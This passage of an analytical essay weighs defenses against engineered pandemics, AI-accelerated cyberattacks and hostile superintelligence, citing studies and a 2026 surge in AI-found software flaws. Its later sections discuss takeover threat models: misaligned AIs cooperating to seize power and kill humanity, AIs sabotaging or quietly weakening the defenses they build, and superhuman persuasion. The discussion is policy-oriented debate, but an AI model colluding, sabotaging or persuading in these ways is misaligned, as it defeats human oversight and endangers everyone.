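Equipment that can do this is already on sale. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options. Upper-room ultraviolet lamps, which shine across the space above people's heads, have achieved the equivalent of 10 to 50 or more air changes an hour in test chambers, and 24 against tuberculosis in hospital rooms. They need a ceiling more than eight feet high and cost about $300 a year each when bought in bulk. If the world needed one for every five people,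 they would cost $480 billion a year, less than half the cost of Bostrom's surveillance system.

Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength than conventional germicidal UV lamps. It barely penetrates living skin and eyes, so the lamps can shine on people directly. The only long-term study of their safety in humans followed six eye doctors for a year. In a chamber test, the lamps inactivated airborne bacteria as fast as 35 to 184 air changes an hour would have removed them. They cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 1,000 square feet, and they produce ozone, which requires extra ventilation or carbon filters.

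Cleaner air has done much less in trials than the laboratory figures suggest. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of ultraviolet light so far, reported in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*. They fitted lamps in the communal areas of four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in alternating six-week periods, with two-week gaps between them. Over 110 weeks, the infection rate was 9 percent lower with the lamps on. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase, so the difference could be due to chance.

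A further analysis, which the researchers added because the trial had run longer than planned, found a statistically significant 12.2 percent reduction in weekly infections. In *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026), two of the researchers estimate that the same reduction across Australia would prevent about 23,000 cases and 90 deaths a year. That would be worthwhile for public health, but 12.2 percent is far less than a fourfold cut. The bedrooms had no lamps, however, so the trial tested only partial coverage and does not show how much full coverage could reduce infections.

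A Danish trial of far-UVC had more dramatic results that are harder to believe. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ordinary care homes with one that had lamps in its common rooms and another that had them in bedrooms too. The home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. The home with more lamps had 31 percent fewer, which could be chance. More light should not protect people less, so something else about the first home probably explains much of its success. For example, its staff cleaned the common rooms every day, while most of the other homes cleaned theirs less often. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and at least one of them is affiliated with the company that made the lamps. They call for a randomized trial.

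Air filters failed in a British trial of 95 care homes, mostly for practical reasons. According to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, a home counted as complying if it used its purifiers at least 20 percent of the time. Staff usually chose the lowest setting because of the noise, and one resident kept switching off the nearest machine to save electricity. Two outside experts calculated that the purifiers provided only one or two air changes an hour, compared with the five that US health officials recommend. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well filters work when they are running, but it shows how a defense can fail when people are able to switch it off.

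Founders Pledge's *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light can cut airborne spread by 30 to 75 percent. Buterin's fourfold cut is at the top of that range. With a 30 percent cut, his three measures together would still bring a reproduction number of 5 down to 0.78. If cleaner air achieved only the 9 percent cut seen in the Australian trial, the number would be 1.01, and success would depend almost entirely on the other two measures, which have less evidence. The trial measured infection rates in care homes, which are only a rough guide to a reproduction number because residents also catch diseases from staff and visitors.

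*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in French nursing homes that will provide better evidence. But no trial in ordinary conditions can show how people would behave during an outbreak that killed half its victims, when they would probably leave the purifiers on.

### Respirators

Protective masks are the simplest barrier, and they also work in places without germicidal lamps. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95 percent of test particles, but air leaks in around the edges, so American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted one cuts what the wearer inhales tenfold. This alone would lower a reproduction number of 5 to 0.5 if everyone wore a respirator whenever they could be infected, but people can't wear one while eating or sleeping at home.

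Respirators therefore make most sense for people who must keep working in an emergency, such as nurses, farmers and power-station staff. If a country had 50 million such workers and a reusable respirator cost $30, equipping them all would cost $1.5 billion. But someone has to buy the respirators before the emergency. Lerner and colleagues expect that many people would refuse if asked to wear masks permanently as a precaution against undetected outbreaks. Unlike lamps, which can run all the time, masks therefore depend on a warning.

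### Getting a warning in time

The United States already has a small version of the monitoring that Shulman imagined. A network called CASPER sequences viruses in city sewage without looking for any particular one. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025.

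SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that analyzes data from the CASPER network, reports that the network once found a single measles case in an area of more than a million people. CASPER has detected measles 21 times, but nobody knows how many cases it has missed. It can also spot signs of genetic engineering. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that CASPER found an engineered virus that turned out to be a harmless product of nearby vaccine research.

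Speed is a weakness. CASPER's fastest warning, in March 2026, came seven days after sampling, and the example disease would have grown more than ninefold in that time. SecureBio thinks it could cut the delay to five days, or to three with much more money. A three-day delay would limit the growth to about 2.6-fold.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a federal detection system costing up to $100 million a year. Nasal swabs at 20 airports would account for $44 million and could reveal a new respiratory disease before it had infected 0.015 percent of air travelers. If the same share of the whole population were infected by then, the example disease would reach most people about four weeks later. That is enough time to hand out stockpiled respirators, but not to manufacture them.

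A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an unfamiliar flu-like virus appears in the sewage of three cities, and officials have to decide how sure they must be before closing anything. The center wants them to settle this while engineers are still building the detectors, because the system might otherwise become "an expensive data generator."

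Today's sewage monitoring networks can detect an outbreak and help start a response, but they do not identify infected individuals, so they cannot provide the threefold cut in Buterin's estimate. That cut depends on tests that would automatically detect individual infections within hours, which he describes as still under development.

### Preventing releases and making vaccines

DNA-synthesis screening acts earlier than any of these defenses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This reduces the number of attacks but does not change a pathogen's reproduction number.

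The measure is cheap and intrudes on very few people, but it needs every supplier to take part. Lerner and colleagues warn that affordable desktop machines may soon let people print DNA themselves, so manufacturers would have to build the checks into the machines too. The measure also does little to stop governments. Shulman notes that the Soviet Union tried to develop deadly pandemic weapons but failed with the biotechnology of the 1980s. If a future program succeeded, he thinks an accidental leak might be more likely to cause disaster than deliberate use. Air cleaning and monitoring would work as well against a leak as against an attack.

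Vaccines are the last defense to arrive, but they can end a pandemic. In 2020, scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, and the first large-scale approvals followed about 11 months later. Governments have since backed a goal of cutting this to 100 days. If nothing else slowed the example disease, it would infect nearly everyone even before then. But at a reproduction number of 1.25, one case would lead to only about 90 new cases every five days after 100 days, compared with about 2.5 million after 11 months. Imperfect air cleaning and fast vaccines might therefore succeed together even if each would fail alone.

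### Attacks that these defenses might not stop

Several simultaneous releases would give a disease a head start. Ten times as many first cases would put the example outbreak a week ahead if the disease spread freely, and 52 days ahead at a reproduction number of 1.25. But if standing defenses kept the reproduction number at 0.28, a thousand first cases would lead to fewer than 400 more. Defenses that are already running therefore work much better against simultaneous attacks than those that start only after an alarm.

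A disease that spreads for a long time without symptoms is harder to handle. SecureBio's detection group, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, worries about a virus like a faster-spreading HIV. Doctors would not know to look for it, and air filters don't stop a virus that isn't airborne. Untargeted sequencing might find it if it shows up in the samples. SecureBio has begun to study monitoring the blood supply as well as sewage. But an early warning mainly protects people who are not yet infected, and those who are would need a treatment.

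Some agents do not spread between people, so their reproduction number is already zero and cannot be lowered. They can still kill many people, but an attacker has to reach each victim directly, which makes extinction much less likely than with a contagious disease. Filters would give some protection indoors. Other agents could attack crops, and Shulman concedes that enclosing farmland at anything like laboratory standards would greatly raise the cost of his plan.

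Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might not recognize, are the extreme case of an engineered pandemic. Biologists warned in 2024 that they could infect animals and plants as well as people, and persist in the wild because natural predators could not digest them. A bacterium living in soil and water does not need to spread from person to person, so quarantine and a low reproduction number would not eliminate it.

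Buterin acknowledges that his arguments about biological weapons don't cover mirror life, although he doubts that it could kill everyone suddenly. Of Shulman's defenses, only the barriers clearly apply, and people would have to live behind them, with a protected food supply, for as long as mirror bacteria survived outside. Nobody today could build these protections in time, but making mirror bacteria is also beyond current technology.

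The largest gap in coverage is in poor countries. By Shulman's figures, people in India have about 100 square feet of housing each, so BSL-4 construction would cost around $100,000 per person, more than 30 times India's yearly output per person. Even a fifth of that would be unaffordable. Lamps and filters are far cheaper, but low ceilings or unreliable electricity would make them harder to use in many homes.

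A country that kept a disease's reproduction number below 1 within its borders could survive while the disease spread elsewhere, because each imported case would start only a small outbreak. Protecting rich countries might therefore prevent extinction, but it would leave billions of people exposed and might not save civilization. Gregory Lewis, in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, guesses that a pandemic begins to threaten civilization's future when it kills about 10 percent of humanity.

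### What needs inventing and what needs paying for

Defenses against an airborne disease that spreads about as fast as known ones mostly lack money and political will. Upper-room ultraviolet lamps, air filters, respirators, DNA synthesis screening and sewage monitoring all exist. Governments could deploy them within years, and they would also reduce ordinary illness, so voters would benefit even without an attack.

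US spending shows that the political will to fund these defenses falls far short. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) sets out what US health agencies think they need for emergencies. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, the agency that funds vaccine and treatment development would need $33.2 billion over three years but would get $5.3 billion at the current rate. The national stockpile would need $2.1 billion next year, up from $750 million. The ASPR document only assesses need, and the president's budget request does not have to match it.

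The outlook for monitoring is mixed. The CDC, the main US public health agency, included metagenomic monitoring at ports of entry in its 2027 budget request, but the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* describes a shortage of money for the existing sewage monitoring program. The RAND Corporation estimates that this existing program could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19. Across the US population, that is about $500 billion, or 5,000 times the annual cost of the system that IFP proposes.

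Public trust is harder to secure. Lerner and colleagues fear that people who distrust official assurances about far-UVC might avoid buildings that use it or damage the lamps. Founders Pledge warns that installing lamps before the public trusts them could cause a backlash, and wants research on safety first. Equipment hidden in ventilation ducts would provoke less resistance, but it cleans the air more slowly.

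Other parts of the defense still need better technology. Far-UVC has to become cheaper, and researchers have to show that years of exposure are safe. Automatic infection tests and general immune boosters, which Buterin estimates would together provide a 4.5-fold cut, are not ready for whole populations. AI can speed up this work without being superintelligent. SecureBio already uses commercial models to check suspicious sequences, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80 percent. AI may also help attackers, and IFP cites a practical virology test on which leading models outscored most experts.

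A superintelligence would have its clearest advantage in defending against mirror bacteria, because no affordable protection is in sight and people may not find one. Until someone does, safety depends on nobody making the bacteria. Few laboratories have the expertise to make them, so for now funders, journals and governments can prevent it by agreeing not to support the work. The agreement would have to hold even after the necessary skills became common.

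## Defenses against cyberattack and hostile AI

Ordinary defense might eventually win outright in computer security. A *cyberattack* exploits someone else's computers, for example to steal secrets, interrupt a service or damage machinery. Many attacks depend on mistakes in software, and any one program contains a limited number of them. A software company can also send a repair to every copy of its program overnight, which nobody can do for human immune systems.

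Other defenses also depend on cybersecurity. Disease detectors, power stations and DNA printers all run on software, so a hostile AI that could break into any computer could switch off the protection against a weapon before using it. Defending against such an AI is much harder than stopping human hackers and may require an equally capable AI.

### How investment changes the balance

The *offense-defense balance* compares the cost of attacking with the cost of preventing or absorbing the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that this balance can shift even when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. In one of their examples, half a wall along a border does little good because attackers can go around it, but a complete wall costs twice as much and is far more than twice as useful. Partly because of the cost, France did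 not extend the Maginot Line along its whole border, and Germany got around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had invested twice as much.

They apply the same reasoning to *zero days*, which are software flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders find and fix *D* of them at random. On average, attackers are left with *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

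| Flaws each side finds | Zero days left for attackers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders have each found only ten flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so more effort on both sides gives attackers more flaws to use. Attackers have the most usable flaws when each side has found half of all the flaws. Beyond that point, defenders have already fixed most of the flaws attackers find.

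Better tools for finding software flaws have the same effect as attackers and defenders both putting more effort into the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought automation could help attackers at first and defenders later, if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers added new ones. Defenders would also gain if automated tools tended to find the same flaws, because attackers would then know of fewer flaws that defenders had missed.

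More investment does not always end up favoring defense. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. Four percent of the missiles get through, so 4 get through if the attacker fires 100, and 40 if it fires 1,000. The ship cannot solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that if both sides build more missiles, this probably keeps helping the attacker.

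### What a delay before patching does

The basic software model assumes that defenders fix every flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, a developer has to write a patch and users have to install it. Suppose that each side finds half of its remaining undiscovered flaws every month. The next table shows how many of the 100 flaws attackers know about and can still use at the end of each month.

| Delay before patching | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
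|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 19 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| One month | 50 | 38 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Three months | 50 | 75 | 88 | 47 | 24 | 12 |

With a three-month delay in patching, attackers have 88 usable flaws at the worst point, compared with 25 if patching is instant. Faster patching also shortens the danger, whereas slower discovery would lower the peak but prolong the danger. If each side found only 10 percent of the remaining flaws a month, the peak would be about 34, but attackers would still have 10 usable flaws after two years.

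Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add ten a month and both sides find each one almost immediately. If patching takes a month, attackers always have about ten flaws to use, however good the defenders' tools are. If it takes a day, attackers have one to use about a third of the time. Developers would do best to find flaws before they release the program, since attackers then never get to use them.

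### What happened in 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws that people find. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, trace the surge to April, when Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview. By November 13, people had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025.

Defenders found many of these themselves. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox web browser after testing an early version of Mythos. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that AI bug-finding will eventually favor defense. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could pay experts to spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed. Mozilla has found no category of flaw that people can find but Mythos cannot. It also found no flaw in this batch that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla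 concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

Finding many flaws doesn't show how many remain, though. OpenAI used its model to find and draft patches for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could give an ordinary user too much control over a computer. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. It also reports that stronger models find more flaws, which suggests that earlier searches were far from finding them all.

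People were already publicly discussing a third of the Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI's model found, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026). If OpenAI and everyone else had searched independently, this would imply that the others had found about a third of all such flaws. The true share is probably lower, because similar tools tend to find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, nevertheless thinks the surge of patches may have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

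For now, defenders have more trouble fixing flaws than finding them. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes Linux maintainers who say they are "completely overwhelmed". Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. Canonical, which distributes a popular version of Linux, moved to updates every two weeks, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

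Hurried patching can itself cause failures. If 1 patch in 1,000 causes a serious failure, an organization that installs 5,000 a year should expect five failures. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that the rush to patch was breaking things, but the evidence for a common cause is weak. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence linking the outages, although the US director of national intelligence blamed patching for the one at the National Security Agency.

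### More attacks, but mostly on old weaknesses

Attackers have also benefited from AI. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

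Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two reports are compatible if attackers were mainly using AI to find neglected weaknesses, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is about flaws that defenders have not discovered, so it has little bearing on attacks like these. An organization that never installs its patches gains nothing when researchers discover more flaws.

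*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about the 2019 model, noting that high investment favors defenders only if companies actually invest. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency's head blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

Organizations that do invest can withstand a large increase in attacks by combining several protections. Suppose a company has three independent layers of defense, each of which stops 90 percent of attacks, so one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If AI lets attackers try ten times as often, a fourth similar layer cancels the increase. A thousandfold increase would require six layers in total. This works only if the layers fail independently, which they would not if an attacker could trick one employee into turning them all off.

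Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable. On December 1, it warned of a "major step change" in AI's ability to attack computers. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the NCSC advised organizations to install security patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many organizations cannot patch that quickly without risking outages.

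Some repairs take much longer because every product that uses a flawed method of encryption or authentication may have to change. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a widely used way of checking that files are genuine, was weaker than intended. The US standards agency has told government bodies to stop using it by the end of 2030. A superintelligence might design better replacements, but somebody would still have to install them in old cars, satellites and factory machines.

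The evidence so far fits the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction better than the second, because attackers are still gaining even though defenders are finding flaws at an extraordinary rate. It does not suggest that defenders need superintelligence against human criminals, since the models that found these flaws are not superintelligent and the remaining work is mostly installing fixes. It also cannot show that attackers' gains are temporary, because programmers may use AI to write code too complicated for people to understand. Mozilla warns that flaws might then multiply faster than anyone could find them.

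### The argument that only a powerful AI could stop another

A criminal who meets good defenses usually looks for an easier target, but a hostile superintelligence that wanted to control the world would eventually have to defeat the good defenses too, and it could invent attacks that nobody had foreseen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no weak AI could protect the world from such a superintelligence.

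Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that a careful company gains little by building a weak but safe AI. The knowledge and chips needed to build AI spread, so a careless company will soon build something stronger. Someone therefore has to stop every careless developer in the world. Yudkowsky calls an action that would do this a *pivotal act*. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power would be necessary.

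He then argues that no *weak* pivotal act exists, because any AI that could stop every other developer would also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong. An AI too weak to be dangerous could do little that people can't already do, and people are nowhere near able to stop one another from building AI.

This is the most direct argument that only superintelligent defense would work. But it depends on the assumption that the main obstacle to stopping other developers is a lack of power, when part of the obstacle is a lack of agreement. A government can already close a data center with a court order and a few police officers, but it may be unwilling to because it doubts the danger or fears that a rival country will keep going. A weak AI system that persuaded governments of the danger, or helped them check whether others were keeping their promises, could change the outcome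 without overpowering anyone.

### Many small steps instead of one act

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, rejected the idea of a single pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that aligned systems could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow quickly. For example, weaker systems could fix the software flaws an unaligned AI would have used to spread and do the profitable work it would have done to earn money. Each improvement would also help people make the next system safer.

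Ten measures that each independently removed a quarter of the danger would leave about 6 percent of it, even though none of them would be pivotal. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns an adversary that looks for whatever the measures have missed, so their effects may not multiply. If one remaining weakness is enough for the adversary to win, fixing the others may achieve very little.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues that a company planning a pivotal act to shut down its rivals by force gives them good reason to distrust it and race against it. He expects the plan to damage trust inside the company too. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he distinguishes the outcome from the act, arguing that humanity may need to change direction but that many people and institutions could bring about the change together. This would make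 coordination harder, but no single group would have to take an extreme risk or seize extreme power.

Steve Byrnes is less optimistic about gradual defense. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he considers a world in which careful people already have aligned AI when somebody careless releases a hostile one. The careful people obey laws, respect property and want to understand their AI's actions before approving them. The hostile AI has none of these restraints, and destroying things is often easier than protecting them. Byrnes fears that adequate defense would require drastic actions that careful people would be unwilling to take, even if their AI could carry them out.

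Whether small steps are enough depends on whether the defenses block the same route of attack or different ones. If an attacker has to get through five layers that each stop 90 percent of attempts, only 1 attempt in 100,000 succeeds. But if there are five separate ways to take over the world, such as biological weapons, cyberattack and persuasion, and the defense against each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59 percent. Christiano's approach therefore works better when each measure blocks many routes, as better alignment research might, than when each blocks only one.

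### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin hopes to block many routes at once. He calls his approach "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that favor defense without putting one authority in charge. In July 2025, he used it to criticize *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, competing American and Chinese developers build misaligned AIs that cooperate to take over, and the AIs kill humanity in 2030.

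Buterin's main objection in *My response to AI 2027* is that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though scientists cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. As part of this argument, he estimates how far such measures could slow a pandemic. The measures would help only if some local authorities kept control of physical security and the hostile AI could neither disable their computers nor persuade everyone that defense was unnecessary.

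Buterin is more optimistic about computer security than most security experts. He expects that developers will eventually have AI that finds every serious flaw in a program, or proves mathematically that none exists, before they release it. Some flaws would remain because people's intentions are hard to express exactly, and others because companies would rather add features than improve security in unimportant programs. He thinks neither problem has to affect the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not write secure code for those systems, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

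He proposes that people defend against persuasion by using AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a slightly less intelligent adviser. It might be impossible for everyone to have such an adviser within a few years, but he thinks it would help a great deal if politicians, officials and key programmers did.

He sets a modest standard for success, because defenses that made a takeover fairly likely to fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position and something to lose. He therefore prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". A hostile AI could take control of a central system for hunting threats, but an air filter would still protect the people in its building.

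### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that more time would help defenders, that building one dominant AI should not be the only plan, and that opposing open-source AI could be risky. He also agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack if a rival developer had an aligned superintelligence. But he doubts such a rival would exist. In his scenario, the leading companies have absorbed, joined or destroyed their competitors by 2028, and all the strongest AIs are misaligned.

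He also argues that defenses that prevent a quick defeat may not prevent an eventual one. France might secure its power grid and computer networks and still lose to an AI that controlled armies of robots from American and Chinese factories. Where it is impractical to shield every target, he thinks society has to go after the attackers, just as governments catch murderers because they cannot completely protect everyone from murder. In his view, the best protection against superintelligence is to ensure that the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned, even if some weaker ones are not.

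Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagree about how far aligned defenders can lag behind an attacker. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects aligning a system to delay a company by more than that. Davidson replied in a comment that installing physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month lag seems acceptable. But the faster AI improves, the more capability defenders lack when they are six months behind. Slow construction also delays defenders, so equipment installed before the crisis is especially valuable.

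They also expect different numbers of independent developers. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20 percent chance of building an aligned superintelligence. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent if their results are independent, but only 20 percent if they all succeed or fail together. The AI researcher Abram Demski suspects that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. More developers also make it more likely that somebody builds a hostile system, so having many is safer only if an aligned AI can usually protect people from the hostile ones.

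In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned AIs could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might do better by exposing the others in exchange for a reward from humans, who can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Finnveden favored offering such deals but doubted that people would offer enough or could tell which AI was being honest. Cooperation among hostile AIs therefore seems less certain, but people have little reason to rely on one AI exposing the others.

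The deepest disagreement is about whether the AI that builds the defenses can be trusted. Buterin's loyal advisers are possible only if somebody knows how to make an AI loyal, and in Kokotajlo's scenario nobody does. Demski pointed out that misaligned AIs could also fail to produce a crucial defense, or produce a weak version. Davidson suggested that human experts could list the most promising defenses themselves and become suspicious if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo thought that an AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and that people would disagree about whether this was sabotage.

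This problem is smaller for defenses that people can test for themselves. An engineer can measure whether a lamp inactivates viruses without trusting the AI that designed it. Checking whether an adviser is giving honest political advice is much harder. Buterin's case is therefore stronger for physical defenses than for defenses against persuasion, and stronger before the leading AIs become superhuman than afterward.

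His proposal also relies more on advanced AI than its emphasis on decentralization suggests. Filters and secure software can work without a superintelligence, but the advisers that would resist a superhuman persuader are nearly superintelligent. Against a hostile superintelligence, d/acc is therefore mainly an alternative to a single superintelligent guardian. It gives less support to the idea that people could win without comparable AI.

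### Could limits on development replace an equal defender?

Preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence would remove the need for an equally capable AI to fight it. Buterin favors slowing the riskiest progress with a treaty on the most advanced chips. He notes that technology for making secure hardware would also help countries verify the treaty. But he worries most about military developers, and thinks exempting them might make the danger worse.

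Kokotajlo wants international regulation of AI development and thinks it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. One commenter doubted this because any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions. Countries can make treaties outside the Council, as they did to limit nuclear weapons, but a treaty that left out a major AI developer wouldn't protect anyone from that developer.

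Yudkowsky himself supports a remedy that does not depend on AI. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would track AI chips and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. His argument about pivotal acts is therefore compatible with the view that people could stop dangerous AI through political action, though getting governments to act would be difficult.

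A chip limit has to become stricter over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 advanced chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. Training would take about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips by its electricity use, but they would have to search homes and offices to find two. If governments also restricted research and the number only halved every two years, training would take about 3,100 chips after ten years. Yudkowsky proposed lowering the limit as methods improved, but a lower limit would cover more people and require more intrusive inspections.

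Short delays avoid most of this difficulty. Gan's 2026 proposals include a delay of up to a year, which governments could enforce mainly by inspecting a few large companies. That would leave time to repair software and improve alignment, but not to install new defenses everywhere. Afterward, people would still have to rely on whatever AI the companies had built.

A limit can therefore replace a superintelligent defender only while governments can enforce it. During that time it may protect people better than a defender would, because an AI that nobody has built cannot find a gap in their defenses. But unless people build a capable defender or find another lasting protection, the limit has to hold for as long as anyone knows how to build an AI that could attack them.
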